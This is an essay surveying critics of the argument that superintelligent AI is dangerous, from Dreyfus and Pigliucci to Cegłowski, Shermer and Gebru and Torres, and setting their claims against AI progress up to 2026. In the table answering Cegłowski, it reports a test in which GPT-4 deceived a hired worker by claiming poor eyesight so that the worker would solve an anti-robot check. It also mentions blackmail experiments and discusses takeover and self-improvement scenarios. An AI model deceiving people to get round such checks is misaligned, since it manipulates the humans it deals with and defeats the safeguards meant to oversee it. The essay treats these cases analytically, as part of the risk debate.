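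Pigliucci used the sugar analogy against transhumanists' fears about AI, but it is a much better objection to their hopes of uploading themselves. Chalmers ended his talk by hoping that a future AI would reconstruct him from brain scans, books and videos. Whether the copy would feel anything is a serious question for anyone who wants to live on inside a computer.

### Bodies and amoebas

Other critics thought that intelligence needs a body. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, started this line of criticism in 1965 with a paper that compared AI to alchemy. He stressed that people interpret words by their context and recognise objects through processes they are unaware of. In later books he added that many human skills depend on having a body. Armstrong and colleagues called his 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially for an outsider, because AI researchers spent decades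 failing at the things he had named. But Dreyfus was badly wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near the limit of their abilities.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen rejected Chalmers's argument outright in his article for the 2012 symposium, "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out". He argued that intelligence develops through constant exchange with its surroundings. A program that improved itself inside a computer would have nothing to test its ideas against, so he expected any great increase in intelligence to come from people and machines connected across the internet.

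Alva Noë, a philosopher at Berkeley, went further in an essay that the Boston broadcaster GBH carried in January 2015. He wrote that nobody had made a system that was even slightly intelligent, and that engineers had yet to match an amoeba. The comparison makes some sense if intelligence means looking after yourself in the world, since an amoeba finds food and avoids harm, and no program in 2015 kept itself alive like that. Noë also credited the intelligence in Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov to the machine's programmers. But they could not beat Kasparov themselves, so at least some of the skill was in the machine.

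Noë also thought that Bostrom's plan to give machines human values was confused. He said that if machines cannot have values, people are just making safe appliances, and if they can, they are persons and imposing values on them is a kind of slavery. The slavery objection raises a real moral question about how to treat such machines. But his point about appliances overlooks how extremely hard it can be to make an appliance safe if it plans towards a goal, whether or not it cares about the goal as a person would. Noë finished by asking whether the weak could persuade the strong that they matter, and hoped that smarter machines might be more reasonable. Although he thought the whole scenario was science fiction, this hope is close to the transhumanists' idea of convergence to goodness.

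### Is general intelligence a real quantity?

Pigliucci had complained in 2009 that nobody could measure intelligence well enough to tell AI from AI+. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection central to his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He said the human mind is also a particular mix of abilities that suited our ancestors, not a general-purpose intelligence. He expected engineers to produce many kinds of AI, each good at different things, because a design that is best in one dimension must be weaker in another.

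The "no free lunch" theorems seem to support him, but Armstrong and colleagues discussed a version of this argument and found that it rules out very little. The theorems show that no problem-solving method beats all others when you average over every possible problem. Most of those problems are random and nobody will ever meet them, so a program could still outperform every human in every situation a human would encounter.

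People can compare two minds without a single scale. If a machine beats people at each of ten skills, it is more capable at those ten, however you weigh them. Kelly's objection has more force when the machine wins at eight and loses at two, because the answer then depends on which two. A machine that is superb at programming and persuasion could still be very dangerous if it couldn't fold laundry, but much less so if it couldn't carry a plan through.

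### What machines could do by December 2026

Success in mathematics is hard to explain away for anyone who thought machines could only shuffle symbols without achieving much. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written in total.

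Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs accepted the proof. Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the machine did not work alone. But Torres adds that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

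In October OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Experts had failed to find a proof for 24 years, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs can only rearrange what people put into them.

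In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. AI has also begun to find mistakes in people's mathematics. According to Torres, at about the same time the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without a machine's help, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so success with them shows less about work where nobody can say exactly what a right answer is.

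None of these proofs required a body, which counts against the strong claim that nothing can reason well without growing up in the world. They don't settle whether physical skill requires growing up in the world. Armstrong and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning takes very little computing power, whereas seeing and moving take an enormous amount. If that is right, a machine without a body should do well at mathematics first.

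### Forecasts that were too slow

The history of AI supported people who thought human-level AI was remote. In 1955 the founders of the field planned a summer of work on language, abstraction and creativity, and every task on their list took far longer than they expected. Many AI researchers were also unworried when Pigliucci wrote his post. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2009 panel of the main American AI association as reporting "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

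Armstrong and colleagues compared forecasts of human-level AI and found no agreement, and no visible difference between experts' forecasts and amateurs'. This is as much a reason to doubt confident claims that AI is centuries away as confident claims that it is coming soon. Yampolskiy replied to the objection that AI is remote by saying that making AI safe might take even longer than building it, and that AI might come early.

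In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. The predictions came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
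|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, by human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
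| AI solves an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The most striking result is in the last row, where the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 implied a wait of about 30 years, but the wait was less than two. Even Todd, who had been unusually bullish, had given only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

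Other reviews rate the forecasters more favorably. The research group Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a hacking test, on which the forecast was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from an expert survey conducted six years before ChatGPT and judged the experts about right overall, whereas the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Some forecasts were also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of a takeoff in 2027 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later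 raised to 75%.

Todd's results are therefore good evidence that people underestimated AI recently, especially in mathematics, and weaker evidence of a general bias. They concern tests and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. None of this proves superintelligence is close, but a thousand specialists were wrong by 28 years about something that was two years away, so a philosopher in 2009 had no basis for confidence about the next few centuries.

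### What became of the four claims

| Claim | What machines would be unable to do | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot have minds | Searle: nothing an observer could detect. Pigliucci: perhaps anything that takes human-like intelligence | Searle's version is untouched. Pigliucci's is refuted for a wide range of intellectual work |
| Thought needs a living body | Reason well without growing up in the world | Refuted for mathematics, open for physical skill, and now mostly restated as a claim about understanding |
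| General intelligence is not a real quantity | Excel at many unrelated things with one system | The prediction is refuted. The point about measurement survives |
| Human-level AI is centuries away | Match people at open-ended work in this century | Not yet refuted, but the confidence behind it has gone |

Some critics have dropped the claim that machines are not intelligent at all. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Anthony Chemero, a philosopher who works on embodied thought, grants that AI is "definitely intelligent" in the everyday sense and denies only that it is intelligent in the way people are. His objection is much weaker than the one Noë made with his amoeba comparison.

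Many of these arguments have shifted from what machines can do to whether they understand. The philosopher Cheryl Chen said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that a person who says "It's raining" has felt rain, and that real understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way ChatGPT is not. In Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists accept that language models have passed Turing's test by many measures and can write the sonnet Turing asked for, but argue that something profound is missing. One of Pigliucci's readers, who worked in AI, made the same kind of argument in 2009. The reader wrote that nobody could make software that tells smoke from steam, then admitted to having written some, but complained that it did not *know* the difference.

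Chen and the roboticists may be right that machines lack understanding, and whether they are right matters a good deal for how people should treat these machines. But a lack of understanding affects the risk argument only if it prevents machines from doing something. It could plausibly explain why they make things up and are clumsy in the physical world, and developers can measure both failings. If those failings disappear and the critics still hold that machines don't understand, then whatever the machines lack was not what kept people safe.

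Kelly expected a collection of specialist AIs, but one general model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions. His point about measurement has held up better, because the model's abilities are so uneven that no single number describes them well. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, takes its title from this unevenness.

People who still think human-level AI is far off can point out that Claude worked on the Riemann proof for months under an expert's guidance. They can also cite Todd's figure that AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and argue that a machine able to do nearly everything people do should be doing more of their work. But companies take time to change how they operate, so slow adoption is weak evidence about what the machines can do.

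## Skeptics who saw a religion or a pseudoscience

Some critics thought they could dismiss the risk argument without deciding whether machines can think, because it sounded to them like a prophecy of doom and such prophecies have a terrible record. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski explained this outside view in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave to programmers in Zagreb and posted on his site Idle Words.

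Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine that people in funny robes knock on the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You question them for an hour and they convince you completely. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so you would judge from experience that they are a cult. Cegłowski thought that people who warned about AI deserved the same suspicion, however good their arguments sounded. He took part of this idea from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who ran LessWrong's censuses. As a young man, Alexander had read several cranks' alternative histories and believed each in turn, though they contradicted one another. He concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement.

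A visitor to LessWrong in 2010 had several reasons to be wary. The believers were few, and their best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had never attended college. The science journalist John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's work, but also thought him fresh and original, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The Singularity Institute asked readers for money to save the world. Nobody could test its central claim until a superintelligence existed, and by then it would be too late. Most people can't spend months studying every strange warning they hear, and these are sensible signs to use in choosing which ones to ignore.

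Resemblance to a cult is a reason to start with a low probability that the argument is right, but it can't show that any step of the argument is false, and good enough evidence can overcome it. If one prophecy of doom in 1,000 is true, a piece of evidence that turns up 20 times as often for true prophecies as for false ones raises the odds from 1:999 to 20:999, or about a 2% chance. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the chance to about 29%. But if clever speakers can persuade you of anything, you will meet convincing arguments equally often for true and false prophecies, so hearing one leaves the chance at one in 1,000.

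The low starting estimate is also less secure than it looks. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so people would find the same record of zero whether their planet had been safe or just lucky.

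Warnings about smaller technological disasters do not have this problem, and some were right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

Cegłowski himself began his talk with a warning of this kind. In 1945, physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They settled the question by calculating that the reaction between nitrogen atoms could not sustain itself, rather than by consulting the record of past prophecies. Cegłowski said they could trust the answer because they understood the physics well. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt both confident predictions of doom and confident reassurances.

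### Carrico and the attributes of God

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, compared transhumanism to religion long before Cegłowski did. He was a fellow of the IEET, the think tank of the transhumanist left, so he knew the people he was criticising. In 2007 he wrote a series of posts against what he called "superlative" talk about technology. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) argued that futurists had given technological names to three traditional attributes of God. He paired each with an ordinary goal that people could work towards together.

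| Attribute of God | Futurists' version | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
| Power over everything | Superlongevity | Healthcare that people freely choose |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Wealth held in common |

Carrico thought the futurists had inherited a confusion from theologians, who had never managed to reconcile God's attributes. A being that can do anything, for example, seems unable to know everything in advance. He cared more about the politics, and argued that people who expect technology to lift them out of the human condition lose interest in their fellow citizens, whom they will always need. He wrote that nobody had to join "a marginal Robot Cult" to have a say in how technology develops.

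This describes the hopes of many Extropians quite well, including the young Yudkowsky's hope that a superintelligence would discover the meaning of life. It fits the fear of AI much less well, because that fear includes no promise of a long life and doesn't require a machine that knows everything. A dangerous machine only has to be better than people at achieving its goals, as a chess program beats every human player without having worked out every possible game.

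Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, agreed with critics in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) that superlative talk was nonsensical and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

A reader who debated the matter on Carrico's blog answered more generally that studying people's motives for using a remedy will not tell you whether it works, since people take both antibiotics and homeopathic remedies because they want to get well. Another reader recalled a member of the SL4 list who said in 2004 that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody on the list seemed surprised. This second reader put the chance that an amateur could do this at "a fat zero". The first reader more or less agreed, but still thought research on the dangers of AI worthwhile.

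### Kurzweil was the easier target

Many skeptics knew the Singularity mainly through Ray Kurzweil, who expected it around 2045. Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, concluded that Kurzweil was a crank rather than a visionary. Kurzweil had described his discovery of the Singularity as a "progressive awakening". He promised that people would control their own mortality and that the universe would eventually "wake up". His charts used events such as the formation of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and the first rock art to show steadily accelerating progress, but Pigliucci complained that the selection was arbitrary. At least one of Kurzweil's dated forecasts had already failed, as he had said in 2005 that by 2010 computers would disappear into people's clothing and write images directly onto the retina.

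Pigliucci ended by adapting the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens. If technology leads to an awakened universe, and Earth is not special, why hasn't some older civilisation woken the universe already? This is a good question for anyone who expects machines, including paperclip makers, to spread through space, unless civilisations like ours are extremely rare. But answering it would not show whether a machine could kill people on Earth.

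Several readers objected that Pigliucci had attacked the wrong claim. One said he had argued "only against the silliest person in the room". This reader also thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, but could not find the faulty step in the argument and admitted that incredulity is not an argument. Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was the most visible person in the room and that Chalmers often cited him. He added that he could not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change.

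He was right that an intelligence explosion would be a case of accelerating change. But Kurzweil used past acceleration as his evidence, whereas in the risk argument AI would cause the acceleration. Kurzweil extended curves to a date and expected a wonderful result, while Yudkowsky reasoned about what a machine with a badly chosen goal would do. That reasoning needed neither a curve nor a date, so the risk argument barely depends on whether Kurzweil's charts and dates are right.

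The Singularity Institute had done much to confuse the argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous with Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity. In *The dawn of a technologically enhanced super-species is upon us*, Shermer described the institute's 2011 summit in New York, where hundreds of "singularitarians" heard about progress towards the date Kurzweil had predicted.

Daniel Dennett, who had been mildly sceptical in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, compared the singularity to an urban legend when the website Edge asked him about thinking machines. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he said the idea combined a little scientific plausibility with an enjoyably frightening punch line, like the story that a person who sneezes, belches and farts all at once will die. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Chalmers had made it harder to dismiss. An urban legend spreads because people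 like telling it, so its popularity is no evidence that it is true. The comparison is a fair warning about famous names, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, since people also enjoy telling some frightening stories that are true.

Dennett was more worried that people would hand control, one reasonable step at a time, to machines that could not think. A doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a malpractice suit, so doctors will defer to it, and in time they may lose the skill to do without it. He thought the internet had already become so important that its collapse could destroy society in days. Dennett offered this worry as an alternative to the fear of superintelligence, but it also weakens Pigliucci's suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine.

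### The cult question and Roko's basilisk

RationalWiki, the debunking encyclopedia, wrote more about the people who believed the risk argument than about the argument itself. By 2021 its entry *LessWrong* credited the site with clear essays on errors of reasoning, and its members with donating to charity and being unusually willing to change their minds, but said that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good". It criticized the site's private jargon, contempt for academic philosophy, reading list longer than *The Lord of the Rings*, and appeals for money on the grounds that Yudkowsky's institute alone was working to save the world. It said the site had come to look less like a cult, though its members remained as like-minded as before.

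When Alexander Kruel wrote to experts in 2010 to ask about the institute's claims, one answered that there were many reasons to doubt "the belief system of a cult". Members of LessWrong discussed whether it was a cult so much that search engines began to suggest "cult" alongside the site's name, and some members switched to writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. One member applied the sociologist Eileen Barker's list of warning signs and concluded that it would class LessWrong as a likely cult. Another wrote in *Against "AI risk"* (2012) that the site "sometimes gives the impression of being a doomsday cult", and suggested paying attention to more kinds of disaster.

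Such public self-examination is unusual for a cult, and so is the disagreement the censuses showed between most members and their founder about the likeliest catastrophe. But RationalWiki also told a troubling story about a former supporter who had become a critic and said the dispute was damaging his health. Yudkowsky offered him a fresh start if he put a notice on all his blog posts saying he had written them "during a dark period of my life". The critic ended the dispute by removing most of the material and adding disclaimers.

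The best evidence for the critics is an affair that began in July 2010. A leading contributor called Roko imagined a future Friendly AI that wanted to prevent as much suffering as possible. About 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would wish that people had built it sooner. It could not change the past. But if people in 2010 could predict that it would punish anyone who had known about it and not donated everything they could, some of them might donate more. It could punish the dead by simulating them. On this reasoning, only people who had heard of the idea were in danger, and that now included anyone who had read Roko's post. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

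Some readers of Roko's post reported nightmares. Yudkowsky insulted Roko and wrote that such a post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Four hours later he deleted the post and all its comments, and he banned the subject for about five years. Roko deleted thousands of his own posts and comments, and later said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Yudkowsky eventually said that the AI would not behave as Roko had described. By then the ban had made the story famous, and many people took it as a sign that LessWrong's members believed Roko's argument.

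The idea has an obvious weakness, which is that once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did in 2010 would use up resources and gain it nothing. The threat seemed possible only because of an unusual decision theory popular on the site, which says you should choose as if your choice also determined every accurate prediction of it. An AI that followed this theory might carry out a threat because people had predicted that it would. Even then, it would have no reason to threaten people who ignore blackmail.

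This story includes hell, forbidden knowledge and an appeal for money. It is fair evidence that some clever people on LessWrong could reason themselves into a panic, and that their leader could make things worse by censoring them. It has very little bearing on the risk argument, which does not involve punishment. In that argument, an AI built to make paperclips kills people because its goal gives no weight to their lives, whether or not they had donated.

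### Cegłowski inside and outside

Cegłowski set out the case for superintelligence in six premises, and the institute, by then called MIRI, praised him for doing so fairly. In addition to arguing from the outside view, he gave about a dozen "inside" arguments against the substance of the case. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in January 2017, answered nearly everything in the talk point by point.

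| Cegłowski's inside argument | MIRI's reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine with no body might not control people | A machine with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat | In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4, with help from researchers, got a worker on an odd-jobs site to solve an anti-robot puzzle by claiming poor eyesight |
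| Emus outwitted Australian soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s | The cleverer side learns between encounters, as people did with rats | Bounty hunters did better than the army, claiming 57,034 emus in six months of 1934 |
| Intelligent creatures need a long childhood, so people would have to raise an AI for decades | A doctor sees about 100,000 patients in a career, and a program could learn from the number Britain's health service sees in 3.6 hours | Companies train models in months on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes |
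| Nobody can operate on the part of the brain that is good at brain surgery | An AI can install a better version of its own program | AI does part of the research that improves its successors, but mostly by helping to train new models |
| AI improves when people feed more data to simple networks, which leaves it little to redesign | That may be so, but safety work should start early | Data mattered enormously, and so did better methods |
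| People cannot even build a secure webcam, so they will not write a flawless moral code | That is a good reason to give AI limited tasks and to plan for mistakes | No company has proved that its leading model is safe |

Cegłowski offered the webcam argument as a reason to doubt that anyone could carry out the believers' solution, and it is a good one. But it is also a reason to worry. If engineers always leave serious flaws in complicated software, and a serious flaw in a superintelligence could be fatal, they should be very slow to build one.

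He also doubted that a clever machine would be ambitious, because the most brilliant person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking marijuana and playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI agreed that people are not maximisers and that a lazy machine might be safe, but pointed out that companies have no financial reason to build one. That has proved correct, since few customers would want a lazy AI.

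Cegłowski then turned to the "outside" arguments, about what such beliefs do to the people who hold them. He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He said its followers build their own God, so even committed atheists can have the comforts of faith. The religion is urgent, needs money, and by his count offers four routes to immortality, including medical nanotechnology and a backup copy kept by whoever is running the universe as a simulation. This account is hard to test. Most LessWrong members were atheists, which fits the theory that they wanted a substitute for religion. It fits equally well with the theory that they had rejected religion for lack of evidence and judged the AI argument by the same standard.

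MIRI answered that a useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. "You sound like a cult" fails that standard because it works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 4. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, MIRI argued, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis would have lost. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the results to tell which one can. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped to prevent famine, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, he would have failed any outside test, because almost nobody else ever has.

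This answer is strong for people who can follow the technical dispute but less useful to those who can't, and Cegłowski's warning was meant for them. MIRI also chose its examples after the fact. For every success like the Wright brothers', many inventors built machines that never flew, and someone who bet against every inventor would have come out well ahead.

Cegłowski's best outside argument was that AI risk was "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by any experiment at the time. MIRI conceded that this was "a huge problem". The problem is much smaller now that there are experiments on emergent misalignment and blackmail. Nobody has tested a superintelligence, and these experiments cannot show that one would kill people, but they could have come out the other way, whereas a UFO cult has no such tests. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion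 in disguise?* (2026) still recommended Cegłowski's talk in June 2026 and quoted the string theory line as if nothing had changed.

His remarks about power have aged better. He said that people who expect a machine to take over the world use that as a reason to try to take charge first. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI the year before, partly because they feared what others might build, and Amodei and several colleagues later left it to found Anthropic for similar reasons. Two of the leading AI companies were therefore founded by people who took the danger seriously. This is a serious criticism of the believers, and an alarming one if they are right about the danger.

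### Shermer's reasons, old and new

In 2017, *Skeptic* magazine ran a special section on the risk argument. Matthew Graves of MIRI argued for concern, and Shermer and Peter Kassan argued against it. Shermer's article, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, began with a list of earlier warnings, including those about nuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. He called the fear of AI a version of one of the oldest myths, in which humans play God and lose control. The list supports his case less than he wanted, since few people conclude that the warnings about nuclear war were foolish just because the world has avoided one so far.

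Shermer had written that fears of AI rested on a false analogy with human nature, since a computer would have no vengeance or greed. The philosopher Émile Torres (2017) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, that safety researchers constantly warn against that analogy. Torres added that builders destroy ant colonies to make room for houses without hating ants. Shermer had also used Chorost's claim that a machine without feelings cannot want anything. Torres answered with the mathematician Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no feelings to hit its target.

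Torres was clearly right about feelings but less convincing about values. He compared an AI having 90% of human values to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly and reaching a stranger. You reach a stranger because similar phone numbers belong to unrelated people. But people with somewhat different values often live together peacefully, so he needed a separate argument that small errors in an AI's values would be fatal. The usual argument is that a very powerful machine would push each error to an extreme.

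Shermer's other main argument came from the roboticist Alan Winfield. For disaster to happen, people must build a human-level AI, the AI must fully understand how it works, make itself superintelligent and start consuming resources, and people must fail to shut it down. Winfield thought this improbable, but the number of steps alone does not show that, because a chain of very likely steps can still be fairly likely. The AI may not need to fully understand itself, since AI now helps to improve models that nobody fully understands. Graves, in Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, accepted that a chain fails if any step does. He replied, much as Yudkowsky had to Kruel in 2010, that several separate routes lead to powerful AI. His reply has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because the other steps still have to happen.

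Shermer returned to the subject in *Skeptic* in July 2024, after ChatGPT had appeared and Yudkowsky had warned in *Time* that everyone on Earth would die. He gave seven reasons for doubt.

| Reason in 2024 | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Computers have no need of evolved emotions such as anger and fear | Shermer in 2017 |
| Stories of takeover project male ambition onto machines | The psychologist Steven Pinker in 2015 |
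| A machine without feelings cannot want anything | Chorost in 2016 |
| A machine with moral feelings could reason its way to caring about others | Singer in 1981, applied to AI by Chorost |
| Progress is gradual, so people will see trouble coming | Shermer in 2017 |
| People clever enough to build such a machine would test it first, and a machine that clever would not blunder over what they meant | Pinker in 2018, with the second half close to Hibbard in 2006 and Loosemore in 2014 |
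| History has produced nothing like these predictions, and disaster needs a long chain of ifs | Winfield in 2014 |

All seven objections are old, and none refers to anything language models had done. The fifth is still a good one, because gradual progress has given people warnings and companies have fixed many faults. But warnings help only if somebody then stops, and competition discourages stopping. The sixth is right that a clever machine will usually know what people mean, but the machine could know this and still do something else.

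Shermer did not dismiss every danger. He recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety that listed four risks worth discussing, including losing control of AIs more intelligent than people. He reserved the comparison with religion for the optimists. As a former evangelist, he found their talk of immortality and godlike machines "a bit too much like religion". Religious language has since spread to people who take the danger seriously. In a later Skeptic podcast, *Are We Building a God?*, he and the journalist Robert Wright discussed what kind of god humanity was going to build.

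The views of ordinary skeptics are harder to establish, because few of the movement's forum threads on the subject are easy to find today. The 22 comments under Graves's article are a small substitute. None called his argument a religion. About six of the commenters said that machines could not really think or be conscious, and one wrote that a computer cannot play chess unless somebody has programmed it to. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned to play superhuman chess from only the rules and games against itself. Other commenters were frightened, praised the article or joked about the *Terminator* films. These few volunteers may well not be typical. If they are, skeptics rejected the argument mostly because they doubted what machines could do, and the comparison with prophecy mattered more to the movement's writers than to ordinary skeptics.

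### From religion to eugenics

Torres later became one of the movement's fiercest critics. In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, money and ideas, and are the reason so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal.

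They traced the ideas to early twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They argued that the old prejudices had survived, citing, for example, a 1996 message to the Extropians list in which Bostrom said that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023. They also argued that talk of saving humanity helps companies gather power and avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing to marginalised people.

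Eli Sennesh and James Hughes of the IEET had answered an earlier version of this criticism in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it left out the transhumanist left. The movements disagreed about AI. Many Extropians wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, Hanson rejected a hard takeoff, and Hughes himself was proud of having criticised "apocalyptic" work on AI risk. Belonging to the bundle is therefore weak evidence of whether someone fears AI. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but scientists of every political opinion still use those statistics.

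A movement's ancestry is better evidence about whom it is likely to overlook. Gebru and Torres had good reason to say that a small, unrepresentative group was making decisions for everyone, and people who accept the risk argument can agree.

Gebru and Torres's technical argument is stronger than their genealogy and does not depend on it. Engineers can test a machine built for a definite job because they can list the conditions in which it has to work. Nobody can write such a list for a system that is supposed to do any task, so nobody can show that it is safe. They concluded that researchers should build AI for well-defined tasks and give up on AGI. They regarded an all-knowing machine as a fantasy, while Yudkowsky expects a machine close enough to all-knowing to kill everybody. But he also thinks that nobody knows how to make a general system safe, and that companies should therefore stop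 trying to build one.

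## Who changed their minds and who did not

Several critics of the risk argument have admitted that AI improved much faster than they expected. Far fewer have come to think that it will probably kill people, and those who haven't are not inconsistent. Hanson and Goertzel always expected machines to surpass people, so recent progress contradicted little of what they had said.

When people admit they were wrong about AI progress, how much this should change their view of the argument depends on why they rejected it. Suppose a philosopher in 2010 gave step 1, human-level AI, a 20% chance and each of the other four steps 80%. That philosopher should have put the chance of disaster at about 8%, and becoming certain of step 1 raises it to about 41%. Suppose a colleague agreed about everything except step 5, and gave only a 5% chance that human values would be hard to build into a machine. The same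 change raises the colleague's figure from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

| Person | Change since the 2010s | Will AI surpass people? | Will it be a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Reversed in public | Yes, perhaps within years | A serious risk |
| Dylan Matthews | Reversed on progress | Takes it very seriously | Leaves it open |
| Scott Aaronson | Moved part of the way | Takes it seriously | About a 2% chance of extinction (2023) |
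| Max More | Restated the objection | Perhaps, but maybe not through language models | A risk, but so is not building it |
| Michael Shermer | Restated the objection | Gradually, if at all | Very unlikely |
| Ben Goertzel | Held firm | Yes, by about 2029 | Possible, but unlikely if the right people build it |
| Robin Hanson | Held firm | Yes, eventually | AI will replace people, which he does not consider a catastrophe |
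| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Held firm and grew more pessimistic | Yes | Almost certainly |

### The Montreal mailing list

Bengio's reversal was the most important. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In the mid-2010s he thought the fear of superintelligence was silly, and his former student David Krueger has described arguing with him about it.

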